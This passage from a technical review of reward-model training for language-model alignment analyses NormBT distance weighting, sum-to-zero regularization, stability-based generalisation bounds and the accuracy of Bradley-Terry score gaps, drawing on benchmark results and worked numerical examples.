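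Under NormBT, the misranked coding pair's gradient is six times as large as the safety pair's. The last two rows show how much a step on the score layer changes each pair's own gap. A step along $z$ changes the gap in proportion to $\|z\|^2$, so the plain loss moves the safety pair's gap 16 times as far as the coding pair's. NormBT cuts this to 1.6 times. Removing the effect of distance on the change in the gap would require dividing by the squared distance.

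It is debatable whether the distance factor should be called a "bias". If some setting of the parameters reproduces the true preference probabilities, then the expected pull of every pair is zero at that setting, and weighting it changes nothing. Both losses therefore have the same target scores. The weights matter because data are limited, the model may be unable to fit every pair at once, and training is short. In the paper's experiments, each model trains on 80,000 pairs once, in batches of 256, which is only about 310 updates, so NormBT mostly changes what the model learns first.

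### Results on RewardBench

The researchers trained gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. One was a random sample from Unified-Feedback, which combines several open datasets. The other was a curated set from Skywork, whose makers had removed overlaps with RewardBench. The researchers updated all parameters with stochastic gradient descent and tuned the learning rate of the plain loss by grid search. The table gives accuracy in percent.

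| Base model and data | Loss | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma, Unified-Feedback | Plain | 72.25 | 95.25 | 40.35 | 77.97 | 75.41 |
| | NormBT | 73.57 | 95.81 | 39.80 | 77.97 | 80.71 |
| gemma, Skywork | Plain | 78.63 | 81.28 | 73.36 | 82.43 | 77.46 |
| | NormBT | 80.12 | 83.80 | 73.46 | 82.50 | 80.71 |
| Llama, Skywork | Plain | 80.31 | 86.03 | 78.29 | 89.86 | 67.05 |
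| | NormBT | 81.48 | 83.80 | 78.73 | 88.78 | 74.60 |

The average rises by 1.2 to 1.5 points, and Reasoning by 3.3 to 7.6. NormBT also scored higher than the plain loss with Llama on Unified-Feedback, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the plain loss's printed average, 75.24, does not match the mean of its four categories, 74.70.

Outside Reasoning, accuracy changed little. Llama trained on the Skywork data lost 2.2 points in Chat and 1.1 in Safety. On Unified-Feedback, gemma's accuracy in Chat-Hard stayed around 40%, which is worse than guessing, so something other than small gradients on close pairs is misleading the model there. The researchers also repeated the comparison with five random seeds on 40,000 pairs. Mean accuracy in Reasoning rose from 65.3% to 70.5%, so the gain there is unlikely to be luck. The overall average rose from 68.2% to 69.6%, and Safety fell by 0.2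 points.

Among the benchmark pairs on which the two gemma models disagreed, NormBT's extra correct answers were mostly at small distances, as the theory predicts. At medium and large distances, the two losses did about equally well on the Skywork data, but NormBT kept some advantage on Unified-Feedback.

Three other baselines, tested only on Unified-Feedback, change the prediction error instead of the distance factor. With gemma, subtracting a margin based on annotators' ratings gave an average of 71.2%, and label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ gave 70.0%, both below the plain loss. Multiplying the loss by the rating margin gave 72.5%. Adding the NormBT weights improved all three. Label smoothing improved the most, with its accuracy in Reasoning rising from 72.3% to 81.0%.

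The most informative ablation reverses the weighting so that distant pairs count more, using weights adapted from an active-learning method. Such methods choose the pairs most worth labelling and tend to favour distant ones. This makes sense with a frozen backbone, because the curvature $\sigma(d)(1 - \sigma(d))\, zz^\top$ grows with the squared distance and a distant pair constrains the score layer more. *When Distance Distracts* argues that when the backbone is also learning, a small distance may only mean that the backbone hasn't learned the distinction yet. The reversed weights raised gemma's accuracy in Safety from 78.0% to 79.0% but lowered it in Reasoning from 75.4% to 72.9%. Since favouring close pairs improves Reasoning, the two results together are better evidence for the mechanism than either alone.

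Other ablations tested the details of the method:

- Using cosine similarity instead of distance removed the gain (71.9% on average).
- Averaging the vectors of all tokens, instead of taking the last token's vector, lowered the average to 69.7%.
- Dropping the running average lowered it to 67.8%, well below the plain loss. Part of that drop may come from smaller steps, because dividing by a distance above 1 shrinks every update.
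- Clipping the gradient of each batch at length 5, with the plain loss, raised accuracy in Reasoning to 78.0%. This common stabilising trick delivers almost half of NormBT's gain in that category without using distances at all.

In best-of-N sampling with up to 402 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, NormBT graders picked answers that a larger reward model scored higher. The larger model was itself trained on Unified-Feedback, so it may share that dataset's faults.

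### Close pairs and label noise

Two answers can be close because they differ in one decisive detail, like the Go functions, or because they are near-duplicates and the annotator had no real reason to prefer either. The plain loss gives both kinds of pair a weak pull, and NormBT strengthens both. If the label on the coding pair in the worked example were wrong, NormBT would still raise the pair's pull from 0.73 to 4.02, even though the model's ranking would be right.

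To see when this helps, suppose a pair has a gap of zero and annotators pick the worse answer with probability $q$. Each label then has a prediction error of one half and pulls the model either toward the right ranking or away from it. The average pull toward the right ranking is $\tfrac12 - q$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. For $q = 0.02$ these are 0.48 and 0.14, so nearly all of the pull is signal. For $q = 0.4$ they are 0.10 and 0.49, so most of it is noise. Weighting a pair multiplies both numbers equally, so it can't improve their ratio. It does change how much of the total update comes from close pairs, which helps if their labels are reliable and hurts otherwise.

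In code and mathematics, a test can often settle which answer is right, so $q$ can be close to zero however similar the texts are. In ordinary conversation, two similar answers are usually about equally good, so under the Bradley-Terry model, choices between them are close to coin tosses. For such pairs, the plain loss's distance factor works as a crude noise filter.

The paper responds that its datasets consist mostly of carefully selected pairs and that the researchers removed pairs with identical ratings, which eliminates declared ties but not labelling mistakes. It acknowledges that noisier data, or data with many near-duplicates, may need extra handling. Its benchmark results suggest that on these two datasets the benefit outweighed the added noise, at least in Reasoning. The flat or falling scores in Chat and Safety could reflect noise from close pairs or the lower weight on distant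 ones. Flipping a known share of labels on close pairs and training with both losses would separate these explanations.

NormBT limits the damage because the size of a pair's gradient on the score layer never exceeds $\mu$. A near-duplicate at distance 0.01 gets a very large weight, but its gradient on that layer is no larger than that of any other pair with the same prediction error.

### How distances grow during training

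So far the distance has been a fixed property of each pair, but training changes it. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, start from the same score-layer formula and ask what happens to the vectors over time. They write the gap as

$$d = \|v\|\, \|z\| \cos\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between $v$ and $z$. Training can widen the gap by lengthening $v$, by moving the two answers apart, or by lining up their difference with $v$. In four models with four seeds each, the length of $v$ stayed within about 2% of 1. Very small learning rates, a few millionths, over about 400 updates probably contributed to that. The distances took up the growth instead. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the average distance rose throughout training, and so did its spread, with a long tail of very distant pairs.

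On separable data, the plain loss keeps increasing the length of a linear scorer's parameter vector. In these models, it also spreads the features apart for the same reason. A pair's influence on training is proportional to the distance between its two responses' features, so the pairs' influence becomes more unequal as the features spread.

Hong and colleagues propose that reward models overfit mainly because the norms of the final vectors, the lengths $\|h\|$ of individual answers, spread out during training. Judging by their plots, growing distances between paired answers are a better candidate. For Llama-3.2-3B, the plotted norms stay between 90 and 93, a spread of a few percent, while the distances grow into the tens. Two vectors with lengths near 92 that are 30 apart differ almost entirely in direction, and a 3% difference in length alone would change a score by only 3%.

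### The sum-to-zero penalty

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty to the loss. For a batch of $B$ pairs, and so $2B$ answers, it is

$$\lambda \left( \frac{1}{2B} \sum_{\text{answers}} r \right)^{2}.$$

The penalty is the square of the batch's mean score. According to the paper, it restrains extreme scores, and the printed gradient pushes each answer in proportion to its own score. That gradient does not match the formula, because the derivative of a squared mean is the same for every answer in the batch. The printed penalty therefore moves all scores up or down together. If the model could set each score freely, the penalty would fix the zero point and leave the gaps between scores unchanged, as would a penalty on the squared sum of a pair's scores. Either the code penalises something closer to the squared scores, or the penalty's effects come through the parameters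 that all answers share.

The effects are measurable, whatever the mechanism. The researchers trained on 51,200 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of the true preferences, so they could judge new answers by the same standard as the training labels. They tested on new prompts, on answers from four language models that weren't used to make the training data, and on both together. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. A τ of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and 0.6 means the rankings agree on 80% of pairs.

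| Model | New prompts, plain | New prompts, penalty | New prompts and new models, plain | New prompts and new models, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.616 | 0.620 | 0.507 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.684 | 0.685 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.587 | 0.611 |

The largest gain, 0.024, means ordering about 1.2% more pairs correctly. This gain is much smaller than the drop from switching to unfamiliar answer writers, which with the plain loss is around 0.1 or more for every model except Llama-3.2-3B, where it is 0.07.

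The paper tested its explanation with three further losses. A hinge loss, which stops rewarding a wider gap once the gap reaches a set size, ranked answers from new models slightly better than the plain loss did with both Llama models, but worse with both Qwen models. The paper counts the better results as support, but the mixed outcome is weak evidence. The second loss added terms that push every preferred answer's score above zero and every rejected answer's score below zero. It did worse than the plain loss in every test. This fits the idea that stretching scores is harmful, but the added terms also force answers to different prompts onto one scale, which could itself be harmful. The third loss divided each gap by the size of the two scores, which removes the incentive to stretch them. It did worst of all, so the sizes of the scores seem to contain useful information.

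At a larger scale, Hong and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B on the Skywork pairs and tested them on RM-Bench. In its hard pairs the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and in its easy pairs the better one does. As the penalty weight $\lambda$ increased from 0 to 0.01, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs and fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs, while overall accuracy stayed at 70%. The penalty seems to have made the grader less dependent on style without making it better at judging content. The model for $\lambda = 0$ was Skywork's own release, so its training may have differed in other ways, but a newly trained model with $\lambda = 0.0001$ scored almost the same on hard pairs (47.9%).

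They also measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions among the final vectors. For Skywork's model it was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench, a gap they interpreted as overfitting. For the model with the penalty it was about 33 on both.

A policy trained against a grader with the penalty wrote answers 39% shorter than those of a policy trained against Skywork's grader. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that adjusts for length, was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the other policy. The paper's abstract describes this difference of 0.6 percentage points as a 7% gain, which is a relative figure.

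### Where the two diagnoses meet

Both papers identify the same quantity, $\|z\|$, and find that it becomes larger or more uneven under the standard loss. Their remedies also have similar drawbacks. NormBT does better on close pairs but sometimes slightly worse on distant ones, and the sum-to-zero penalty improves results on hard pairs but worsens them on easy ones.

*When Distance Distracts* and Hong and colleagues identify different pairs as the problem. *When Distance Distracts* addresses close pairs that receive too little training, and its method, NormBT, changes only how much each pair counts. Because every weight is positive, a wider score gap still lowers every pair's loss, and on separable data the scores can keep growing. Hong and colleagues address overconfidence from vectors that have moved too far apart, and their penalty leaves each pair's effect on the model proportional to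 the distance between its vectors.

One ablation in *When Distance Distracts* bears on both accounts. It adds a normalisation layer before the score layer, which brings the final vectors to a similar length. If uneven lengths were the main problem, this should have helped considerably, but it gave slight gains in some categories and did worse than the plain loss in Reasoning. Two vectors of equal length can still be close together or far apart, so the layer doesn't even out how strongly different pairs change the model.

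## What does a smooth loss guarantee about unseen pairs?

If no single training pair can change a reward model much, the model cannot have reached a low training loss by memorising particular pairs, so its loss on new pairs should be similar. The theory of algorithmic stability turns this idea into a bound on the gap between the two losses. A training method is uniformly stable with constant $\varepsilon$ if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any example by at most $\varepsilon$, averaged over the random choices in training. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) credits Bousquet and Elisseeff with formalising stability in 2002. Hardt and colleagues extended it in 2016 to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters using one random example or a small batch at a time.

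Suppose a developer trains a model, swaps one training pair for a fresh pair from the same distribution, and trains again. The retrained model has seen the fresh pair, so its loss on that pair equals, on average, the original model's training loss. By stability, the original model's loss on the fresh pair is within $\varepsilon$ of the retrained model's. The original model never saw that pair, so its expected loss on new pairs is within $\varepsilon$ of its training loss. The difference between these two losses is the generalisation error. Lei and Ying (2020) give this result for independent examples in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

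This argument doesn't depend on the number of parameters. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that the definition favours no particular form of model and depends only on how much the output changes when the training set changes slightly.

### Two runs that differ in one pair

For SGD, the proof compares two training runs whose datasets differ in one of their $n$ pairs. Both runs start from the same parameters and visit the dataset positions in the same order. Suppose each pair's loss is $L$-Lipschitz and $H$-smooth in the parameters, and let $\eta_t$ be the size of step $t$.

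Most steps use a pair that both datasets contain. With a single parameter, such a step multiplies the difference between the two runs' parameter values by $1 - \eta_t c$, where $c$ is the curvature of the loss somewhere between those values. The loss is convex, so $c \ge 0$, and smooth, so $c \le H$. If $\eta_t \le 2/H$, the factor lies between −1 and 1, so the step cannot push the runs further apart. This conclusion holds for any number of parameters.

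With probability $1/n$, a step uses the pair that differs. Each run then moves by at most $\eta_t L$, possibly in opposite directions, which adds at most $2\eta_t L$ to the distance between them. After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $\frac{2L}{n}\sum \eta_t$. Since the loss on any pair changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance,

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t.$$

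$L$ appears squared because it limits both how far the changed pair can move the parameters and how much that movement can change the loss. The smoothness constant does not appear, because it only determines which step sizes are allowed.

With 80,000 independent pairs and 80,000 steps of size 0.01, the step sizes sum to 800 and the bound is $0.02\,L^2$. For a linear scorer on fixed features, $L$ is the length of the largest feature difference. If $L$ is 1, the loss on new pairs is within 0.02 of the training loss. If $L$ is 10, the bound only guarantees a gap of at most 2, which is useless when an untrained model's loss is about 0.69. Rescaling the features doesn't help, because dividing them all by 10 divides $L^2$ by 100 but SGD then needs steps 100 times as large to learn the same scores.

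The generalisation error may still be tiny even when the bound is useless, because the proof assumes that the differing pair always moves the two runs in opposite directions as far as possible.

### What smoothness buys

Training very little makes the bound small. With no steps, the bound is zero, but the loss is 0.69 on both training and unseen pairs. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Stability and Optimization Error of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Pairwise Learning* that this trade-off between stability and optimisation error is unavoidable. The expected loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most twice the stability constant plus the optimisation error, which is how far the training loss remains above its minimum. For the hardest convex, smooth losses, that sum cannot shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a method that converges very quickly must be less stable.

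One way to balance the two is to take about $n$ steps of size about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 80,000 pairs the step size is about 0.0035, and the stability bound above falls to $0.007\,L^2$.

Without smoothness, even a shared pair can increase the difference between the two runs. Under the hinge loss, one run may have a score gap just below 1 and the other just above it. The pair then contributes a full gradient to the first run and none to the second. Lei and Ying still obtain the optimal rate for the hinge loss, so in these bounds smoothness mainly saves computation. Their hinge-loss result uses on the order of $n^2$ steps, which for 80,000 pairs is about 6.4 billion, compared with about 80,000 for a smooth loss.

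### Pairs that share answers

The argument so far treats each comparison pair as an independent draw, as theoretical work on reward models often does. For example, *VRM* (2026) bounds a reward model's ranking errors under the assumption that all records, each containing a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, are drawn independently from the same distribution.

The assumption fails if answers appear in several pairs. 400 answers form 79,800 pairs, almost as many as in the example above, but a single unusual answer affects 399 of them. *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* (Zhou, Lei and Kabán, 2025) handles this with the standard identity that the average over all pairs from $n$ answers equals the mean of the averages over every way of splitting the answers into $n/2$ pairs that share no answer. With 400 answers, each split contains only 200 independent pairs.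 Using all 79,800 pairs reduces the noise somewhat, but the remaining uncertainty depends on the number of answers.

Shen and colleagues work in this setting. They draw $n$ single examples independently, and each SGD step pairs a randomly chosen example with all those used earlier. For a convex, smooth loss they prove

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{4L^2}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \eta_t.$$

The constant is 4 instead of 2 because a changed example can enter a step as either member of a pair. The generalisation error can also be twice as large as $\varepsilon$, since turning a training pair into a fresh one means replacing both examples. The table compares the two sampling assumptions, each with about 80,000 steps of size 0.01.

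| Training data | Bound on $\varepsilon$, $L=1$ | Bound on generalisation error, $L=1$ | Bound on $\varepsilon$, $L=10$ | Bound on generalisation error, $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 independent pairs | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| 80,000 answers, paired with one another | 0.04 | 0.08 | 4 | 8 |
| 400 answers, paired with one another | 8 | 16 | 800 | 1,600 |

Forming more pairs from the same answers does little to improve the rate at which error shrinks. Yang, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Stochastic and Online Gradient Descent Algorithms for Pairwise Learning*, pair each example only with the one drawn just before it and still reach the optimal rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. An earlier analysis had an additional error of $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of stored examples paired with each new one, so it gave no useful guarantee for $s = 1$.

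Neither setting quite matches reward modelling. In the pairwise-learning papers, any two examples can form a pair, and a typical task is to rank examples labelled positive above examples labelled negative. In reward modelling, annotators compare language-model answers to the same prompt and label the pair, not each answer. The prompt, with all its answers and labels, is therefore a better independent unit. The ordinary theory then applies, but $n$ is the number of prompts.

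OpenAI ran into this problem with InstructGPT, whose annotators ranked several answers to each prompt. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), comparisons from the same labelling task were so correlated that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all tasks into one dataset. They instead treated all the comparisons from a prompt as a single batch element.

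Labels from the same ranking are strongly correlated. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. If the 36 labels were independent, there would be about 69 billion possible combinations, but nine answers can be ranked in only 362,880 ways. A single pass over the shuffled pairs trains the network on each answer eight times, even though it uses each pair only once.

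The stability argument plausibly explains why grouping helped. In one shuffled pass, replacing one prompt's ranking changes 36 steps and can move the parameters by up to $72\,\eta L$. With grouping, if the loss for a prompt is the average over its pairs, the replacement changes one step and moves the parameters by at most $2\eta L$. This comparison assumes equal step sizes. Shuffled training with steps 1/36 as large would have the same bound as grouping, so some of the benefit could come from training less on each prompt.

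### Choosing some pairs more often

Developers may want to train more often on certain pairs, such as those with large gradients. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound for convex losses that covers any rule for choosing pairs, even a rule learned from the training data. They use the PAC-Bayes approach, in which one fixes a reference distribution before seeing the data and pays a price for departing from it. The reference $P$ here is uniform sampling of pairs, and $Q$ is the distribution that training actually uses. With suitable step sizes, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in $n$, the generalisation error is at most

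$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(1/\delta)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$. The bound holds for nearly every dataset one might draw, whereas the bounds of Shen and colleagues hold only on average over datasets. It also requires a bounded loss, which the pairwise logistic loss satisfies only if the score gaps are bounded.

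The weakness is that $Q$ describes the whole sequence of choices, so the penalty for departing from uniform sampling adds up over the steps. Suppose a sampler ignores half the pairs and draws uniformly from the rest. The penalty is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ per step, or about 55,000 over 80,000 steps. Dividing by $\sqrt{80{,}000}$ leaves nearly 200, which is far too large to be useful. To keep the total penalty at 1, a sampler could favour half the pairs by only about 0.5% relative to uniform sampling. Sampling pairs in proportion to the NormBT weights would far exceed that limit, since those weights differed by a factor of ten between the coding pair and the safety pair.

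The result is therefore informative only when sampling is very close to uniform. It is not evidence that stronger adaptive sampling is harmful, because an upper bound can be loose.

### How far can one changed comparison move the scores?

A penalty on the size of the parameters makes training more stable. If it raises the curvature of each pair's loss to at least $\gamma$ in every direction, a step on a shared pair now brings the two runs closer together. The effect of the changed example fades instead of accumulating, and Shen and colleagues obtain

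$$\varepsilon \le \frac{8L^2}{\gamma n}$$

for a constant, sufficiently small step size, however long training lasts. With $n = 80{,}000$ and $\gamma = 0.01$ this is 0.01 for $L = 1$ and 1 for $L = 10$, a quarter of the values without the penalty. Like a penalty on the scores, this one leaves $L$ finite only if the developer keeps the parameters within a fixed range, which the theorem allows.

Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, bound the change in the scores themselves, whereas bounds on $\varepsilon$ concern the loss. Their method is meant for Tournesol, where people compare videos to decide which ones a recommender should show more often, and an accidental click should not distort the results. They call a method Lipschitz-resilient with constant $K$ if changing, adding or removing one comparison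 moves the vector of all scores by at most $K$ in Euclidean distance.

They assume that the scores have a normal prior distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and that no comparison is larger in size than some $r_{\max}$, which is 1 for a simple choice between two videos. The most probable scores given the data are then Lipschitz-resilient with constant

$$K = 4\sqrt{2}\; r_{\max}\, \tau^2.$$

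The reason is much the same as for SGD with a penalty. The prior adds a curvature of $1/\tau^2$ in every direction, and a single comparison contributes a bounded gradient, so it can move the minimum only a limited distance.

The strength of this guarantee depends on $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$ the constant is 5.7, which allows one click to raise one video's score by 4 points and lower another's by 4. At $\tau = 0.1$ the constant is only 0.057, but with that prior the predicted chance that people prefer the better of two typical videos is only about 57%, so learning a large difference in quality takes many comparisons. Without a prior there is no bound. The guarantee also fails for models that accept comparisons of unlimited size, because a single extreme entry can then move the scores by any amount.

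In this result every video has its own free score, whereas a reward model computes all scores from shared parameters. For a linear scorer on fixed features, a similar argument works. Suppose the developer minimises the average loss over $n$ pairs plus $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, and no feature difference is longer than $R$. Flipping one label changes the gradient of this objective by at most $R/n$, so the optimal $\theta$ moves by at most $R/(\gamma n)$, and the score gap of any pair changes by at most

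$$\frac{R^2}{\gamma n}.$$

With $R = 10$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $n = 80{,}000$, the bound is 0.125, so one wrong label is nearly harmless. But if 1% of the labels (800) are wrong, the bound grows to 100. A guarantee about changing one label therefore offers little protection against a systematic error that many annotators share.

### When the whole network learns

The loss is no longer convex in the weights once training adjusts more than the last layer. In the three-layer toy model, where the training pair's score gap is $\theta^3$, one step of size 1 on this pair moves two runs with weights of 0.1 and 0.2 to about 0.115 and 0.260. The distance between them grows by 45%, even though both runs use the same pair and $\ell$ is convex in the score gap.

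Without convexity, smoothness only guarantees that a step multiplies the distance by at most $1 + \eta H$. At $\eta = 0.01$ and $H = 25$ that is 1.25, which compounds to a factor of about five billion in 100 steps. Shen and colleagues get around this by assuming a loss between 0 and 1 and steps that shrink like $c/t$. If the number of steps equals $n$, their bound falls with the amount of data like

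$$n^{-1/(1 + Hc)}.$$

When $Hc = 1$, ten times as much data cuts the bound to about a third, but when $Hc = 10$, it lowers the bound by only 19%. A network with a large $H$ therefore needs a very small $c$ for more data to lower the bound much, and steps that start small and keep shrinking may not train it well.

Another problem is the Lipschitz constant, which Lei and Ying warn can be so large for deep networks that stability bounds become meaningless. Developers rarely know its value for a language model, but the score layer alone gives a lower bound. When the model ranks a pair badly wrong, the size of the gradient on that layer approaches the distance between the two responses' representations, and the distances that Hong and colleagues measured in Llama-3.2-3B grew into the tens. With $L = 30$, the bound of $0.02\,L^2$ from the 80,000-pair example is 18. The learning rates of many actual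 training runs can't simply be put into the bound either, because those runs use Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients, and the proofs cover only plain gradient steps.

Lei and Ying offer a way to avoid the worst-case $L$. For a smooth, non-negative loss, a low value implies a small gradient. The logistic loss shows this clearly, since the size of its slope is never greater than the loss itself. They therefore measure how far the parameters move on average when one training example changes. If the root-mean-square movement is $m$ and the average training loss is $F$, the expected generalisation error is at most

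$$\frac{H m^2}{2} + m\sqrt{2HF}.$$

For $H = 25$, $F = 0.1$ and $m = 0.01$, this is 0.024, while the bound based on $L = 10$ is $Lm = 0.1$. A well-fitted model thus gets a better guarantee. The formula holds without convexity, but showing that $m$ is small still requires it, at least for the average training loss, so the difficulty with deep networks remains.

Researchers have begun to extend stability bounds from the reward model to the policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) shows that if the method for fitting a preference model has a stability constant of order $1/n$, the expected generalisation error of the resulting policy is also of order $1/n$. One sufficient condition is that every possible answer's probability is above some fixed minimum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token answers, so that minimum would have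 to be below about $10^{-47}$. Such policy losses depend on the logarithm of a probability, which is extremely steep at values that small.

### Average loss on the same kind of pairs

Even a tight bound covers only the average loss on new pairs from the training distribution. It limits ranking errors because every pair in which the preferred answer gets the lower score has a loss of at least 0.69. With an expected loss of 0.2, at most 29% of new pairs can be misranked. These errors could all fall on one kind of pair, such as the nearly identical coding answers, if such pairs are rare in the distribution. The bound also does not apply to pairs that the distribution leaves out, or to the answers of a policy that has changed since annotators made their comparisons.

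A developer can usually estimate the same average better by setting some pairs aside for testing. With 2,000 independent test pairs and a pairwise accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about one percentage point, and the calculation doesn't require convexity or a value for $L$. It does assume independence, so all the pairs from one prompt should go on the same side of the split. If a developer split InstructGPT's comparisons at random, the test set would contain answers used in training, often with labels that follow from the training labels. For example, if $A$ beat $B$ and $B$ beat $C$ in the training data, a developer would learn very little about new prompts by testing the model on $A$ and $C$.

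## Does predicting preferences well mean that the scores are right?

A test on new comparison pairs measures how well a reward model predicts choices. Filtering answers and training a policy also depend on the sizes of the score gaps. Good predictions are much weaker evidence that those sizes are right, because the sigmoid flattens at both ends and quite different gaps can give almost the same probability.

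### From gaps to probabilities and back

The slope of the sigmoid equals the curvature of the loss, $\sigma(d)(1-\sigma(d))$, so it never exceeds 1/4. If the true gap for a pair is $d$ and the model's gap is $\hat d$, the probabilities $p = \sigma(d)$ and $\hat p = \sigma(\hat d)$ therefore satisfy

$$|\hat p - p| \le \tfrac14\,|\hat d - d|.$$

A model whose gaps are all within 0.2 of the truth predicts every preference probability to within 0.05.

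Recovering the gap from the probability means inverting the sigmoid, which gives $d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This function has slope $1/(p(1-p))$, so

$$|\hat d - d| = \frac{|\hat p - p|}{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}$$

for some probability $\tilde p$ between $p$ and $\hat p$. The factor that multiplies the error is the reciprocal of the loss's curvature, and in terms of the gap it equals $e^d + 2 + e^{-d}$. Its smallest value is 4, and it has no largest value. The last column of the table gives the gaps that a model could have learned if its predicted probability is within 0.001 of the truth.

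| True gap | Probability | Factor $1/(p(1-p))$ | Possible learned gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.004 to 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.8808 | 9.5 | 1.99 to 2.01 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 405 | 5.66 to 6.52 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 2,983 | 6.62 and up, with no limit |

Suppose the true score gap between two answers is 6 and the model has learned 8. The predicted probability is then 0.9997 instead of 0.9975, an error of about 0.002, and the expected loss on the pair is 0.0028 above its minimum. If the true gap were 0 and the model had learned 2, the same error in the gap would raise the expected loss by 0.43, about 155 times as much. Pairwise accuracy is the same for gaps of 6 and 8 because both rank the pair the same way. In 1,000 such pairs, annotators should prefer the worse answer about 2.5 times if the gap is 6 and 0.3 times if it is 8.

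### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Even so, a reward model's gaps could become accurate with enough data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their paper on the Bradley-Terry model. In their setting, each answer has a fixed embedding, a vector of $k$ numbers between 0 and 1, which a feed-forward network turns into a score.

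The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The true score is a bounded, smooth function of the embedding. A number $s$ measures the smoothness and corresponds roughly to how many derivatives the function has.
- Few pairs have a near-certain winner. The share of pairs in which a given answer's chance of winning is below $t$ must be at most $C t^a$, for some constant $C$ and some $a$ between 0 and 1. With $a = 0$ this is no restriction, and with $a = 1$ the permitted share halves whenever $t$ halves.
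- The network has mostly zero weights, none larger than 1 in size, and it grows with the number of comparisons $n$ at a prescribed rate.
- Training comes close enough to the lowest training loss that such a network can reach.

The error in the predicted probabilities then goes to zero. Sun and colleagues measure it by the average log ratio of true to predicted probability, capped at a constant so that one confident mistake can't make the average infinite. Apart from logarithmic factors and the network's depth $L$, it shrinks like

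$$\varphi_n \propto n^{-\frac{(1+a)s}{(1+a)s + k}}.$$

A corollary converts this into a statement about gaps. For most pairs, and up to a constant,

$$|\hat d - d| \lesssim \frac{\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{\hat p}}{\tilde p(1-\tilde p)}\,\sqrt{\varphi_n L}\,\log n.$$

The denominator is the inverse-sigmoid factor again, and Sun and colleagues take it as a reason to compare answers of similar quality. The numerator partly offsets its effect. The corollary holds for either answer's probability of winning, and when the gap is large, the less likely winner's probability is close to zero, which makes the square roots small. With that probability, the fraction is about 5.7 at a gap of zero and about 40 at a gap of 6. The same training error therefore allows an error in the gap about seven times as large at 6 as at zero, whereas the inverse-sigmoid factor alone grows a hundredfold.

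Sun and colleagues summarise the theorem as convergence to the true reward up to an additive constant. This is correct in the limit, but convergence is extremely slow for embeddings of realistic size. With $s = 2$, $a = 1$ and $k = 4{,}096$, the exponent is $4/4{,}100$, so halving $\varphi_n$ takes more than $10^{300}$ times as many comparisons. Real reward models may learn much faster if the true score depends on only a few directions in the embedding, but the theorem doesn't assume that. The theorem shows that the method is consistent, but a developer can't use it to work out how accurate the gaps are after 80,000 pairs.

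### When only the order matters

Best-of-N sampling only needs scores that rank the answers correctly, and the gaps between the scores don't have to be accurate. Sun and colleagues call a learned score order-consistent if it ranks every pair of answers in the same order as the true score.

This requirement is looser than fitting the Bradley-Terry model, so other training methods can meet it. Sun and colleagues propose splitting every pair into two examples, with one answer labelled "won" and the other "lost", and training an ordinary classifier on them. The score is the classifier's log odds of "won". It estimates how often an answer beats a random opponent, so it depends on the opponents as well as the answer.

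Suppose half the opponents have a true score of 0 and the other half have a true score of 6. An answer with a true score of 3 wins half its comparisons, so its classifier score is 0. An answer with a true score of 6 wins 75% of its comparisons, so its classifier score is 1.1. The classifier scores put the two answers in the right order, but the gap between them is 1.1 instead of 3.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on answers from six language models, using existing reward models with added noise as simulated annotators. They tested both approaches with best-of-500 sampling and judged the selected answers with the original noise-free reward model. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers were more robust as the noise increased. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, apart from a scale factor,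 so the classifiers' advantage under noise did not come from a wrong assumption about the annotators. The experiment supports the case for classifiers in best-of-N sampling, but it is not evidence that their scores would suit uses that depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

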